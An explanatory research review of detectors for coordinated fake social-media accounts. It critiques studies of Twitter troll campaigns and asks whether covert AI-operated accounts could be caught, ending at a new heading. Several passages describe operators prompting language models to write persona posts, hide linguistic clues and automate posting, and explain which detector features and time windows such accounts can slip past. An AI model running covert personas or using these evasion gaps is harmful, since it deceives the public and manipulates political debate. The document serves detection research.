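# Campaign-agnostic detection of coordinated fake accounts, and whether it can find covert AI-operated accounts

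## Fake accounts, campaigns and what a detector is asked to recognise

Coordinated inauthentic behaviour is the practice of running several social-media accounts together while hiding who runs them or that they are run together. Governments and firms for hire use it to praise a party, discredit an opponent or make an opinion look more popular than it is. Since 2018 the large platforms have announced many of their removals of such networks, and some have released data on the removed accounts. Researchers use that data to train detectors, which are programs that classify an account as fake or genuine from its record.

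A campaign-agnostic detector is designed to work on campaigns that supplied none of its training examples. A campaign is a set of accounts that pursue one goal for one operator over a limited period (in practice, usually the accounts a platform removed at one time). The operator is the state, company or person who controls the accounts and sets the goal. Suppose researchers trained such a detector on accounts that Twitter removed in 2018, most of them troll accounts that paid people ran by hand. In 2026 they try it on an account that a language model runs. The account posed as a football fan last month, but now it argues about an election, in another language and at other hours, because its operator rewrote a few lines of instructions. What in the account's record could the detector still recognise?

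### A moving definition

Facebook coined the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" in July 2018, while announcing further action against the Internet Research Agency, the Russian company that had used the platform to influence the 2016 US presidential election. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2024) traces how the definition then changed. The first version covered groups of Pages or people who mislead others about who they are or what they are doing. By October 2019, when the company published *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (2019), fake accounts had become central to the definition. Meta's current policy, *Inauthentic Behavior*, requires that false identities be central to the operation and that the operators use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic. An earlier version also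 required that the operators mainly seek to manipulate public debate. Meta has removed that condition, so a network could in principle qualify while its accounts still post only about subjects such as football.

Throughout these changes, Meta has said that it acts on deceptive behaviour, not on what the accounts post, and its *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) repeats this. Campaign-agnostic detectors follow the same principle, because the topic is the first thing to change between campaigns.

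Twitter used a different definition. In October 2018 it opened a public archive of "information operations", a term it limited to manipulation that it could reliably attribute to a government or a state-linked actor. A detector trained on this archive learns from accounts that Twitter both found and attributed. Nobody knows how well these accounts represent the ones it missed.

### Automated, AI-written, coordinated, deceptive

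People who talk about "bots" and "trolls" often conflate four properties of an account: whether it is automated, whether an AI writes its posts, whether it coordinates with other accounts, and whether it deceives people about who is behind it. Each can occur without the others. A weather station's account that posts the temperature every hour by script, under the station's own name, is only automated. A shop's account is only AI-written if the shopkeeper has a language model draft the announcements, says so, and posts them by hand. Campaigners who agree to post the same hashtag at noon under their real names are only coordinated. Someone working alone who writes and posts by hand as an invented nurse is only deceptive. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) uses cases like the last two to argue that coordination and inauthenticity are independent of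 each other, and that harmfulness is independent of both.

Some measurements support the distinction between coordination and automation. *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election* (2020) reports almost no correlation between how strongly Twitter users coordinated and their scores on Botometer, a public tool that rates from 0 to 1 how automated an account looks. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (2020) likewise concludes that coordinated behaviour does not necessarily imply automation. But Botometer has missed whole botnets, so errors in its scores could be hiding a link. The example of the campaigners with their hashtag is therefore a stronger argument for the distinction.

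Automation is also much older than AI writing. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes traditional social bots as following scripts and fixed rules, whereas newer ones use a language model to write text that fits the conversation. Current campaigns combine the properties in different ways. One for-hire operation based in Israel, described in Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), had all four. Its clusters of fake accounts used an AI company's model through a programming interface and automatically posted comments that boosted the network's main accounts. Russian operators prompted ChatGPT for comments promoting a sham think tank, the International Burke Institute. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes AI-written text and hidden identities in that case, but reports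 no automated posting. AI use no longer distinguishes one campaign from another, since every network in Meta's H2 report used generative AI in some form, if only for a profile photo.

Here, an AI-operated account is one where a language model chooses the posts and actions with little or no human input per action. It is covert if it passes as a person. Such an account is automated, AI-written and deceptive, but it may not be coordinated with other accounts. If the operator runs only one, a method that looks for accounts acting together will not detect it.

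### Building a detector

A supervised detector learns from accounts already labelled fake or genuine. The fake examples usually come from a platform's list of removed accounts. Genuine examples, called control accounts, are harder to obtain because no platform publishes a list of accounts known to belong to real people. For *Unraveling the Web of Disinformation*, Saeed, Ali and colleagues (2024) drew 500 accounts at random from a 1% sample of public tweets, but they say they cannot guarantee that none belonged to a campaign. For *LOBO*, Echeverría, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2018) started with one real user and collected the accounts that user followed, then the accounts those accounts followed, and so on for up to four steps, assuming that real people seldom follow bots. This gave them more than a million English-speaking controls.

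The choice matters because the program learns whatever separates the two groups, relevant or not. If the controls write in English and the fake accounts mostly write in Arabic, the program can score very well by learning to tell English from Arabic.

Next the researchers turn each account into a row of numbers, called features. These might include the share of posts that are retweets, the share sent between two and three in the morning, and the average sentence length. Features that measure the same side of an account, such as profile data, posting times or writing style, form a family. The researchers then train a classifier to find combinations of values that go with one label or the other. A common choice is the random forest, which consists of many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an account's features (are more than 60% of the posts retweets? is the account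 less than a year old?) and then assigns a label. Each tree is trained on a different random part of the training data, and the forest counts their votes. The researchers also choose the share of votes needed to flag an account as fake. A lower threshold catches more fake accounts but also flags more genuine ones.

Finally, the researchers test the detector on accounts they kept out of training. In ten-fold cross-validation, they split the data into ten parts, train on nine and test on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been the test set once.

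Here is an invented result for 100 accounts, of which 20 are fake:

| | Fake | Genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 6 | 24 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 74 | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Recall is the share of fake accounts that the detector flags, here 18 of 20, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are in fact fake: 18 of 24, or 75%. The false-positive rate is the share of genuine accounts that the detector flags, 6 of 80, or 7.5%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall,

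F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which comes to about 82%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a detector cannot earn a high F1 by flagging everybody. Macro-F1 repeats the calculation with "genuine" as the class sought (about 95% here) and averages the two, which gives 88%. Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 92%, but it is a poor guide: a detector that never flagged anyone would reach 80% on the same accounts and catch nothing.

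Recall and the false-positive rate each use only one column of the table, so they don't change if fake accounts become rarer while the detector and the accounts are otherwise the same. Precision uses both columns and falls as fake accounts become rarer, and on a real platform far fewer than one account in five belongs to a campaign.

### Unseen accounts and unseen campaigns

"Tested on accounts it had never seen" can describe two different tests. In the easier one, researchers randomly split the accounts from one campaign, or from a mixture of campaigns, into training and test sets. The test accounts are new to the detector, but it was trained on others from the same campaigns. Accounts run by one team may share working hours, posting software, a creation week and stock phrases. A detector that has learned these patterns will find the team's remaining accounts without having learned anything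 about fake accounts in general. In the harder test, researchers withhold the whole campaign from training.

Echeverría and colleagues measured how much worse a classifier performs on kinds of bots it was not trained on. They gathered more than 1.5 million bots in over twenty very different collections. The "Star Wars bots" posted only quotations from Star Wars novels. The "Bursty bots" sent a handful of tweets with disguised links just after they were created and never posted again. Other collections contained bought followers, job spammers, or retweeters of an Italian politician. When the researchers trained the classifier on 70% of each collection and tested it on the remaining 30%, it was over 97% accurate. They then ran a test called LOBO ("leave one botnet out"), in which they trained the classifier on all the collections but one and tested it on the one left out. For some collections,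 it detected fewer than 1% of the bots.

Botometer, a widely used tool, performed just as unevenly. It scored 99% of the sampled retweeters of the Italian politician above 0.5, but under 3% of the Bursty bots.

These were mostly scripted bots with unrelated purposes. Troll accounts probably vary less, because they all exist to persuade, so the drop below 1% does not predict how troll detectors would perform. It does show that a score from a random split is almost useless for predicting performance on the next campaign. Echeverría and colleagues also found that, for certain botnets, adding a small portion of the accounts to the training data was enough to identify the rest. That helps against an operator who keeps using the same botnet. It helps much less against one who can change persona, schedule and purpose every month, because the defender is then always waiting for the first examples.

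### Three steps of transfer

The football fan of 2026 differs from the removed accounts of 2018 in three ways, and a detector may handle one of these changes but fail on another.

One is the step to a new campaign, in which people still run the accounts but the goal, country and language differ. The operator may be the same. After Meta removed an Iranian network of 294 Instagram accounts and a few Facebook assets at the end of 2025, the people behind it dropped the elaborate personas and original posts of the first network and created accounts that did almost nothing except comment. Even for a detector trained thoroughly on the first network, the second network's behaviour would have been partly new.

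Success across many human-run campaigns does not show that a detector can find AI-operated accounts, because those campaigns all rely on human labour. Human-run troll accounts can carry traces of that labour, such as activity that follows work shifts, pasted text and mistakes in a foreign language. A language model need not leave any of these traces, though it may leave others. Writing style can also change while people still run the accounts. The operators in the Burke Institute case instructed ChatGPT to hide any linguistic clue that they were Russian.

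Finally, a detector has to recognise the same account after its behaviour has changed. Operators were making such changes by hand well before they had AI agents. In a Russian network aimed at Hungary's 2026 election, some Pages had posted legitimate news for months or lain dormant until the operators renamed them all at once, just before the campaign began. Averaging over an account's whole history hides this kind of change. Suppose an account makes 900 posts about football, 10% of them retweets, and then 100 posts about an election in the last month, 80% of them retweets. Its overall retweet share is 17%, still close to the 10% from when it posted about football. Measuring only the last month shows the change, but relies on just 100 posts.

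### Who can see what

Outside researchers work from public posts, profiles and their timestamps, and they can see less of this material than they used to. Twitter once showed which application had sent each post, a useful clue to shared software, but that field is gone. Twitter also ended free access to its data while Saeed and colleagues were still doing their research. In *Beyond Content*, Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu (2026) regard public activity logs as the main data left for detection research.

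Platforms can see accounts' posts and also the devices, IP addresses, phone numbers and advertising payments behind them. Operators know this, and Meta describes networks that used proxy servers, clean devices and separate staff for each brand. Meta also sees only what happens on its own services. It says behavioural detection remains effective against operations that use AI, but its evidence is the networks it disrupted, which leaves out any it failed to detect.

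AI companies can see the prompts that operators send to their models. OpenAI could read the Burke Institute operators' Russian instructions and their requests for Russian-language summaries of the channels they ran, neither of which appeared in public. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes another set of users who asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several platforms, and who had it polish their internal work reports. This evidence is direct, but a company has it only while the operator uses its models. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) reports that a Russian operation the company had already exposed turned to other companies' tools to make its videos. An operator can also download an open-weight model and run it privately, so that no AI company sees the prompts.

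These views are most useful when combined. Meta found the Burke Institute's 24 accounts and Pages on its services after OpenAI shared what it knew. An academic detector has only the material that operators chose to make public, so its failure on an AI-operated account does not mean that a platform with login data would fail too.

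## The detector tested on 19 Twitter campaigns

Saeed and colleagues ran the harder kind of test, training a detector on one campaign and using it to look for accounts from others. Researchers had mostly built troll detectors for one campaign at a time, and this study made "campaign-agnostic" detection a goal in its own right. It appeared in 2024, but by Twitter's dating the company detected all the campaigns in it between October 2018 and November 2019, and ChatGPT was released three years after that. Saeed and colleagues call their data "clean" for that reason, so the study describes how people ran troll accounts before language models could do the writing.

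### The removed accounts

The fake accounts came from Twitter's public archive. The researchers also used the first two sets in the archive to develop their classifier. When those sets were released, the Los Angeles Times (2018) reported that they contained 3,841 accounts affiliated with the Internet Research Agency and 770 that may have been based in Iran, with ten million tweets in total. The other sets came from Russia, Iran, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, China, Venezuela, Ecuador, Catalonia and Bangladesh. The largest set, from Saudi Arabia, had 5,929 accounts, and the smallest, from Russia, had four.

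The results probably rest on about 30,000 accounts, although the paper describes a larger sample. It reports 19 countries, almost 80,000 accounts, more than 200 million tweets and nine terabytes of media, but the campaigns it lists add up to 30,478 accounts from nine places. In 2021, Twitter gave the same figures of 200 million tweets and nine terabytes for its entire archive, which then held 37 datasets, so the paper's larger totals probably describe that archive.

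Some of the 19 sets came from the same campaign. Two of the Chinese sets, with 744 and 197 accounts, total 941, almost exactly the 940 accounts that Uren, Thomas and Wallis (2019) analysed in *Tweeting Through the Great Firewall* as one operation against the Hong Kong protests. Seckin, Pote and colleagues (2024), who prepared 26 sets of the same kind in *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations*, found that researchers could use the platform's own documentation to merge two Chinese sets, two Venezuelan, two Russian and three Iranian. Training a detector on one part of an operation and testing it on another is closer to the easy test.

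Outsiders cannot easily repeat the study on newer campaigns because Twitter, since renamed X, stopped publishing such datasets in early 2022 and now gives them only to members of a research consortium.

### Seven shared traits

Saeed and colleagues began by looking for habits that campaigns from different countries shared. Much of what they found came from the "source" field, which named the application that had sent each tweet. Seven scheduling services, including Hootsuite and IFTTT, had sent 15.6 million of the campaigns' tweets. On average they accounted for 30% of a campaign's tweets, and for nearly all of them in two Venezuelan sets. Some troll accounts also posted from many applications, up to 115, compared with a maximum of 16 among 500 randomly chosen genuine users. The averages hardly differed, at 2.50 for troll accounts and 2.26 for genuine users.

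Some campaigns used apps that imitated Twitter's own. Twitter required every application to have a unique name, so anyone who wanted to pass off their own software as "Twitter for Android" had to change the name slightly. One imitation had an extra space before "Android", which a reader would hardly notice, and sent 106,636 of the campaigns' tweets. Another, "Twitter for iphons", sent 12,523. Saeed and colleagues suggest that such apps let operators automate their accounts while making each tweet appear to come from an ordinary phone.

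Other traits concerned what the accounts posted. In some campaigns, up to 78% of tweets were retweets. Unrelated campaigns also retweeted the same messages, such as a request to follow everyone who retweeted it. Six sets, from Iran, China, Russia and Saudi Arabia, contained identical sentimental advice about love and friendship. The researchers interpret this as filler that made the accounts look harmless. Three Iranian sets contained the same religious messages, some condemning Shia Muslims and others praising them.

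The last trait was timing. Four sets used the app with the extra space mainly between 2013 and 2015, and four showed bursts of posts from an application called "Moments Internal Auth" between 2016 and 2019. Saeed and colleagues thought this might be a sign of strategic coordination between governments, but also considered it plausible that somebody was selling the same software to several of them.

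The evidence for coordination between governments is weak. Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, looked for it in 26 campaigns from 16 countries. For pairs of states, they measured how often one state's accounts retweeted or replied to the other's, and how similar the two groups were in their links, hashtags, retweets and wording. In 197 tests, no pair stood out to a statistically significant degree from genuine accounts that had discussed the same topics at the same time. They did not examine whether the accounts shared posting applications, so a common supplier remains possible.

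The Chinese sets contain direct evidence of a trade in accounts. Uren and colleagues found that many of the accounts were former spam or marketing accounts, of a kind that resellers offer for a few dollars. More than 630 tweets contained phrases such as "test new owner". The accounts had posted in Indonesian, Arabic, Korean and other languages about subjects including British football and pornography. The earliest activity in line with Chinese government interests dated from April 2017. DFRLab's *Twitter’s Hong Kong Archives* (2019) also describes commercial bots that the operation had repurposed.

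This matters because the archive includes an account's entire history, including posts from before it joined the campaign. Three of the four sets that used the imitation Android app were Chinese, and they used it years before April 2017, so earlier owners selling followers or advertising probably posted most of those tweets. The follow-me retweets fit the same explanation. A detector that learns such habits may help find resold spam accounts, but accounts newly registered by an operator won't inherit those habits.

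Saeed and colleagues go further and conclude that only malicious accounts used the imitation apps. They searched a 1% sample of tweets from 2022 for the names on their list and found only two messages. But the main app was popular in 2013–2015, so a search of 2022 tweets cannot show who used it then. Registering lookalike names was also a common practice, according to navras, who counted 27 variations on "Twitter for Android" alone (*Twitter’s Identification of Bots*).

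### Forty-five numbers per account

The researchers then represented each account with 45 features in four families. The last column of the table shows the F1 score of a classifier using each family alone.

| Family | Features | Clue the researchers had in mind | F1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account attributes (10) | Number of tweets, account age, followers, accounts followed, language setting, length and language of the profile description, mentions per tweet, tweet length, share of retweets | Accounts created in batches, following one another and promoting chosen messages | 96.3% |
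| Posting hours (24) | Share of tweets sent in each hour of the day | People posting in office shifts | 88.9% |
| Writing style (8) | Words, different words, stopwords and punctuation marks per tweet; word length; sentence length; reading ease; ratio of function words to other words | Templates and unnatural wording | 87.4% |
| Posting source (3) | Number of applications, share of tweets from imitation apps, share from five regular Twitter apps | Scheduling services and imitation apps | 64.2% |

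These features capture less than the seven traits do. The classifier examines each account separately, so it can't detect that two accounts retweeted the same message or posted the same advice. It also has no feature for shared agendas or for several campaigns using the same app in the same year. The 24 hourly shares measure an account's daily routine, not any of these similarities. The features reflect the use of scheduling services only indirectly, because every scheduled tweet lowers the share that came from Twitter's regular apps.

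Some of the style features probably measure which language an account uses more than its style. Tweets from genuine accounts averaged 1.9 stopwords (very common words such as "and", "the" and "is") in 12.7 words, or 15%, while those from troll accounts averaged 1.4 in 15.2 words, or 9%. Stopwords make up well over a third of ordinary English prose. If the researchers counted only English stopwords, as these low figures suggest, the feature largely measures how much of an account's text is in English. Reading ease has a similar problem because the researchers measured it with the Flesch score, which combines sentence length with syllables per word and was designed for English.

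### Results within one campaign

To develop the classifier, Saeed and colleagues ran ten-fold cross-validation on 500 control accounts and 500 troll accounts, once with trolls from the Russian set and once with trolls from the Iranian set, and averaged the results. Each test stayed within a single campaign, which is the easier kind of test. A random forest did best of the four kinds of classifier they tried, with an F1 of 97.8%, recall of 97.6% and precision of 97.9%.

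Adding the other 35 features to the account attributes raised F1 by only 1.5 percentage points. The two features that most influenced the forest's decisions, the share of retweets and mentions per tweet, are also account attributes. Posting source was by far the weakest of the four families when used alone, but it caught some accounts that the other three had misclassified.

That weakness limits the damage from the later loss of the source field. Twitter first hid the field from readers, though Newsweek reported that its programming interface still supplied it. Judging by the table, a detector without the three source features might score almost as well. But outsiders could no longer observe four of the seven traits, because scheduling services, imitation apps, the number of applications and the shared timing all came from this field.

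A few of the reported figures do not fit the set-up. With equal numbers of troll and genuine accounts, the source family's recall of 71.1% and precision of 57.2% would give an accuracy of about 59%, but the paper reports 76.7%. An accuracy of 76.7% would fit a test set in which fewer than a third of the accounts were trolls. The researchers also ran an unbalanced test, with 33 Venezuelan accounts and 500 genuine ones, and report a recall of 99.6%. Recall on the Venezuelan accounts would be 97.0% if the detector caught 32 of them and 100% if it caught all 33, so the published figure must be an average over both classes, dominated by the genuine accounts. It therefore shows little about how well the detector finds rare trolls.

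### Results on unseen campaigns

For the harder test, the researchers trained the forest on one campaign at a time and applied it to all the others. After training on the Russian set from October 2018, it flagged 24,247 of 25,667 accounts from other campaigns, or 94%. This is much better than the worst results that Echeverría and colleagues got on unfamiliar bots.

The 94% is recall only, and it comes from the best training set. The forest learned very little from tiny sets, the smallest of which had only four accounts, but size was not the only factor. In Saeed and colleagues' chart of the results, which appears to run from best to worst, the Iranian set of 770 accounts comes second and the Saudi set, the largest, comes eighth. Someone choosing a training set before the next campaign appears cannot know which one will work best.

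Pooling the accounts also hides differences between campaigns. More than half of the 25,667 accounts came from the Saudi set, the largest Chinese set and the set from the United Arab Emirates. The forest missed 1,420 accounts, which could in principle include every account in the Chinese set of 744, the Russian set of 416 and the Iranian set of 248. Pooled recall would still be 94%, but a detector that missed entire campaigns would not be campaign-agnostic in any useful sense. The paper doesn't report recall for each unseen campaign, which would show whether this happened.

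The overlap between sets from the same country hardly affects this result. The two other Russian sets had only 420 accounts between them, so even if the forest had caught every one, recall without them would still be about 94%. The overlap matters more for the results of training on an Iranian or Chinese set.

To estimate false alarms, Saeed and colleagues ran the same detectors on 629 other accounts from their random sample of Twitter users. The detector trained on the Russian set flagged the most, 11 accounts (1.75%), and most of the others flagged none. The 1.75% is only the highest rate observed, though the researchers call it an upper bound. With only 629 accounts tested, that detector's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.9% to 3.1%, and a detector that flagged none could still have a rate of nearly 0.5%. Where trolls are rare, rates in this range can produce more false alarms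 than correct detections.

The same training set gave both the highest recall and the most false alarms. If the researchers trained on all of its roughly 3,600 accounts with only 500 controls, the imbalance could have biased the forest towards the label "troll". A training set of four trolls and 500 controls could have biased it towards the opposite label. Some of the difference between training sets may therefore come from these proportions rather than from how useful each campaign's accounts were as training examples.

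### What the control accounts may explain

All these results depend on the control accounts, which Saeed and colleagues took from a random sample of tweets and did not match to the campaigns by language, period or topic.

Language is the easiest difference to see. About 63% of the troll accounts had English as their language, compared with only 26.7% of the controls. With equal numbers of trolls and controls, a rule that called every English-language account a troll would be right about 68% of the time. That is far below 98%, so language cannot fully explain the result, but it does help the classifier for reasons unrelated to deception. The researchers noticed the imbalance and argued that testing across campaigns with different shares of English speakers reduces the bias. It should, because a detector that relied on English alone would fail on campaigns that used little English.

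Testing across campaigns still does not remove a difference between trolls and controls that all the campaigns share, and the controls in every run came from the same random sample of tweets. Such a sample favors active users, because someone who posts fifty times a day is far more likely to appear in it than someone who posts once a week. The sampling method alone would therefore make the controls look unusually active. The genuine accounts averaged 5,433 tweets and the trolls 2,483, one of the widest gaps in the study. A classifier could learn that less active accounts are trolls, and this rule would work well across campaigns. It would also produce few false alarms among the 629 other genuine accounts, because they came from the same kind of sample.

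The widest gap between troll and genuine accounts, in how often they mentioned other users, is hard to believe. Troll accounts reportedly averaged 9.06 mentions per tweet, compared with 0.63 for genuine ones, but their average tweet was only 86 characters long, which leaves little room for nine usernames and a message. The researchers may have counted mentions differently in Twitter's archive and in the data they collected themselves. If so, the classifier may have used mentions, one of its two most influential features, to tell the two data sources apart.

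The other most influential feature was the share of an account's posts that were retweets. Heavy retweeting is on the list of shared traits, but retweets made up only 16% of the average troll account's posts, compared with 31% of the average genuine account's. The share also varied between campaigns. Seckin and colleagues counted 4% in a Bangladeshi set and 83% in one from Ecuador. The feature may still have helped, because a decision tree can treat a low share, a high share, or both as suspicious. But these figures don't support the claim that state-backed accounts in general retweet more than other people.

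Most of the remaining differences were small. Saeed and colleagues compared the trolls with 1,000 genuine accounts on twelve characteristics using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It ranges from 0 if the distributions are identical to 1 if they do not overlap. All twelve differences were statistically significant, but with about 30,000 trolls in the comparison, any gap above roughly 0.05 would be. Apart from mentions, the gaps ran from 0.10 to 0.21, so many trolls look like ordinary users on each of these features. The forest's accuracy must therefore come from combinations of these features or from the few features with wide gaps.

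Better controls were available. Guo and Vosoughi (2022), in *A Large-Scale Longitudinal Multimodal Dataset of State-Backed Information Operations on Twitter*, had already published background tweets from the same periods and on similar topics for 28 sets of state-backed accounts. Seckin and colleagues later collected more than 300,000 control accounts by searching for people who had used a campaign's hashtags on the same days as its accounts. These controls are flawed too, because popular hashtags attract spammers, whom the dataset labels as genuine, and because each control account has a much shorter record than a troll account. Still, a detector that could tell a Venezuelan troll from a Venezuelan arguing about the same election in the same week would be closer to detecting deception.

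A later paper with the same first author gives another reason for caution. *ALETHEIA* (Saeed, King and Huang, 2025) used a random forest on the same ten account attributes as a baseline for a new method. Its F1 was 60% on a Russian campaign, 61% on a Chinese one, 62% on a Venezuelan one, 77% on an Iranian one and 87% on one from the United Arab Emirates, compared with 96.3% for these attributes in 2024. On the three lowest-scoring campaigns, the forest ranked a troll above a genuine account about 60–62% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. The controls were again 500 random accounts, but from a 2022 sample, and the campaigns were partly different. Researchers also tend to spend less effort tuning a baseline than their own method. None of this obviously explains a drop of up to 36 points, and the later paper does not discuss the drop. The score of the account attributes, and with it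 most of the original detector's performance, may depend heavily on which accounts are compared.

### The 116 accounts in the wild

Saeed and colleagues also looked for troll accounts that Twitter had not identified. In a sample of tweets from 2017, they found 2,696 accounts that had posted at least once from the Android app with the extra space. Their detector flagged 116 of them, or 4%.

This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that only malicious accounts used the app, because the detector would then have missed 96% of the trolls. More likely, most of these people were ordinary users or commercial spammers with an unofficial app, in which case using the app is poor evidence against the 116 as well.

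The researchers acknowledge that they have no definite proof. As supporting evidence, they show that some flagged accounts had retweeted the same messages as known campaigns, including praise for Venezuela's government and a denial that Syria's had carried out a chemical attack. Some had also posted the same inspirational quotations. But sincere supporters of either government could have retweeted those messages, and such quotations circulate widely. The words most typical of the flagged accounts are also inconclusive. They include Arabic words for God, as well as "igualdad" (equality) and "8m", the Spanish shorthand for the women's marches of 8 March. Others are "unfollowers" and "stats", which are common in automatic posts from follower-tracking apps.

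Many of the flags may also be false alarms. At the highest false-alarm rate the researchers had measured, 1.75%, 2,696 genuine accounts would produce about 47 flags. The detector flagged more than twice as many, so it may well have found some real trolls. But everyone in this group had used an imitation app, which the detector counts against an account, so their false-alarm rate is probably higher than the one measured on a random sample of users.

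### The argument about evasion

Saeed and colleagues expected operators to adapt, but gave two reasons why their detector would still work. First, it combines several kinds of evidence, so it may still detect an account whose operator changes one habit. Second, changing habits makes a campaign harder to run or less effective. Without scheduling services, someone has to send the messages by hand, which takes far more effort. Accounts that retweet each other less often spread the campaign's message to fewer people.

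The researchers did not test either reason by changing the accounts' behaviour and running the detector again. Their averages weaken the retweeting example, because troll accounts already retweeted about half as much as genuine ones. An operator who cut back further would not necessarily look more genuine to this classifier, and one who retweeted more might reach more people and be harder to detect. The scheduling example assumes that a person has to take over posting when an operator stops using a scheduling service. It is sounder for the campaigns in the study, because their operators had to choose between simple automation and paid staff.

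## Coordination networks and message content tested across campaigns

The 2024 detector that flagged 94% of accounts from unseen campaigns examined each account separately. In 2020, two research teams tried other kinds of evidence. One compared what groups of accounts did at the same moment, but its detector lost much of its accuracy on new campaigns. The other looked at the content of single posts and had to retrain its detector every month.

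### From shared actions to a network

Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020), in *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, built their detector on coordination networks, which are graphs where each node is an account and each edge joins two accounts that did the same thing, usually at nearly the same time. Researchers already used such graphs to study campaigns after a platform had removed them. Vargas and colleagues wanted to know whether the graphs could also expose a campaign still running.

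They drew six networks for each group of accounts. Five connect accounts that, within one minute of each other, posted the same text, retweeted the same material, used the same hashtag, mentioned the same user or shared the same link. The sixth connects accounts in the group that retweeted one another, with no time limit.

Suppose account A posts a hashtag at noon, B posts it 40 seconds later, C posts it 40 seconds after B, and D posts it at three o'clock. Edges connect A to B and B to C, but not A to C, because they posted 80 seconds apart. D is not in the network. The researchers then summarized each network with seven numbers. In this example, the network has three nodes and two edges. Its largest connected cluster has three accounts, the average cluster size is three, and the standard deviation of cluster sizes is zero. Accounts have an average of 1.33 edges, with a standard deviation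 of 0.47. Seven numbers for each of six networks make 42 features.

The researchers computed these features for single days and for whole weeks, combining seven daily networks into one for each week. They trained a random forest on the previous 60 days and used it to label new activity as campaign-like or not. The classifier labels whole groups of accounts, so someone has to assemble each group first. Twitter had already done that for the accounts in its archive, but on a live platform, deciding which accounts to examine together is a large part of the work.

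### A new campaign and a new crowd

The ten campaigns in the study were active in 2018 and 2019 and ranged from 60 accounts to almost 24,000. For comparison, the researchers collected tweets from members of the US Congress, members of the UK Parliament, academic and professional security researchers, and a random set of users. They chose the first three communities because people with common interests also coordinate for legitimate reasons. The full dataset contained 166 million tweets.

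On later activity from campaigns it already knew, the forest reached an F1 of 98%. On unseen campaigns its best F1 was 71%, with recall of 88% and precision of 60%. This test was harder than the one in 2024 because the comparison community was also new to the detector, whereas in 2024 the genuine accounts in training and testing came from the same random sample. The researchers calculated a confidence interval of 69–73% by repeating the experiment with three random seeds on the same ten campaigns, so the F1 on an eleventh campaign could fall well outside it.

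The 71% F1 also depends on the share of test cases that were campaigns. In that version, the forest trained on five campaigns at a time, and one test case in three was a campaign. In another version, it trained on two, about one test case in nine was a campaign, and F1 fell to 40%. Most of this gap probably comes from the mix of test cases rather than the number of training campaigns. The published averages imply that the first forest wrongly flagged about 29% of genuine cases and the second about 23%. If one test case in nine had been a campaign, the first forest's F1 would have been roughly 42%. A detector that flagged everything would score 50% on the first mix and 20% on the second.

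Group size may also have helped the forest. Eight of the ten campaigns had about a thousand accounts or more, while the comparison communities had between 527 and 818. Some of the features that indicated a campaign were counts, such as the number of accounts in the shared-link and identical-text networks. Vargas and colleagues note that a campaign's accounts never all coordinate at once, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

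### Why Congress looked like a campaign

Many of the forest's false alarms occurred when genuine groups reacted to the same event. On 5 February 2019, the day of the State of the Union address, members of Congress posted a surge of coordinated tweets that the forest misclassified as a campaign. It also misclassified tweets from Congress reacting to the president's declaration of a national emergency that month, and tweets from British MPs marking Remembrance Sunday. Politicians' staff may also post for them or schedule tweets in advance.

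Correcting for big events would not solve the problem. Vargas and colleagues examined the ten days that the random forest misclassified most often and could connect only three to an event. The other seven were fairly quiet days with a mixture of coordination types. Most errors in any single run fell on days outside these ten.

The campaigns also had little in common with each other. Accounts in one Saudi campaign posted identical tweets for most of 2018, then stopped and mainly shared the same links and hashtags. A Turkish campaign used a steady mix of these tactics. When the researchers plotted the weekly features so that similar weeks lay close together, most campaigns formed their own clusters with little overlap. The researchers concluded that coordination is a matter of degree, and that yes-or-no verdicts would lead platforms to suspend legitimate users.

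### A simpler rule with different controls

Schoch, Keller and colleagues (2022) objected to these comparison groups in *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world*. Trolls pretend to be ordinary citizens interested in a topic, and members of Congress are a poor stand-in for them. Schoch and colleagues instead sampled users who lived in the target country and posted about as often as the trolls. A stricter comparison group included only users who had also posted the campaign's hashtags during the same period.

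Their detector needs no training. It flags an account if it posted the same text as another account within one minute, or if the two retweeted the same message within one minute of each other at least ten times. Across the campaigns with more than 50,000 tweets, this rule caught an average of 74% of the accounts. In the Internet Research Agency's American campaign, it caught more than 80% of the accounts while flagging about 1% of the comparison users.

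Schoch and colleagues attribute the pattern to how campaigns employ people. Managers want convincing personas but can't easily check how much effort each worker puts in, so workers who don't care about the cause save effort by copying messages between accounts.

The 1% figure is probably too optimistic for genuine groups. The rule compares accounts only within the sample, and two colleagues who post identical messages will rarely both end up in a random sample of a country's users. The troll accounts, by contrast, came as nearly complete groups. Schoch and colleagues checked one genuine grassroots campaign, a German appeal to get vaccinated against COVID-19, and found about as little copying as in the random samples. That evidence is useful but covers only one campaign, and other genuine groups, such as the politicians, do synchronise.

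The test may also be circular, because Twitter may have found the campaigns by looking for the same copying. Schoch and colleagues addressed this by using South Korean secret service accounts whose names came from agents' laptops.

A one-minute window can miss slower coordination. In *Identifying Coordinated Accounts on Social Media through Hidden Influence and Group Behaviours*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2021) show suspended accounts that promoted the same conspiracy theories less than six hours apart in one case and more than half a week apart in another. Schoch and colleagues found they could widen their window considerably before false alarms rose, but they suggest staying below eight hours, which would still miss the slower case.

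### Content clues that expire

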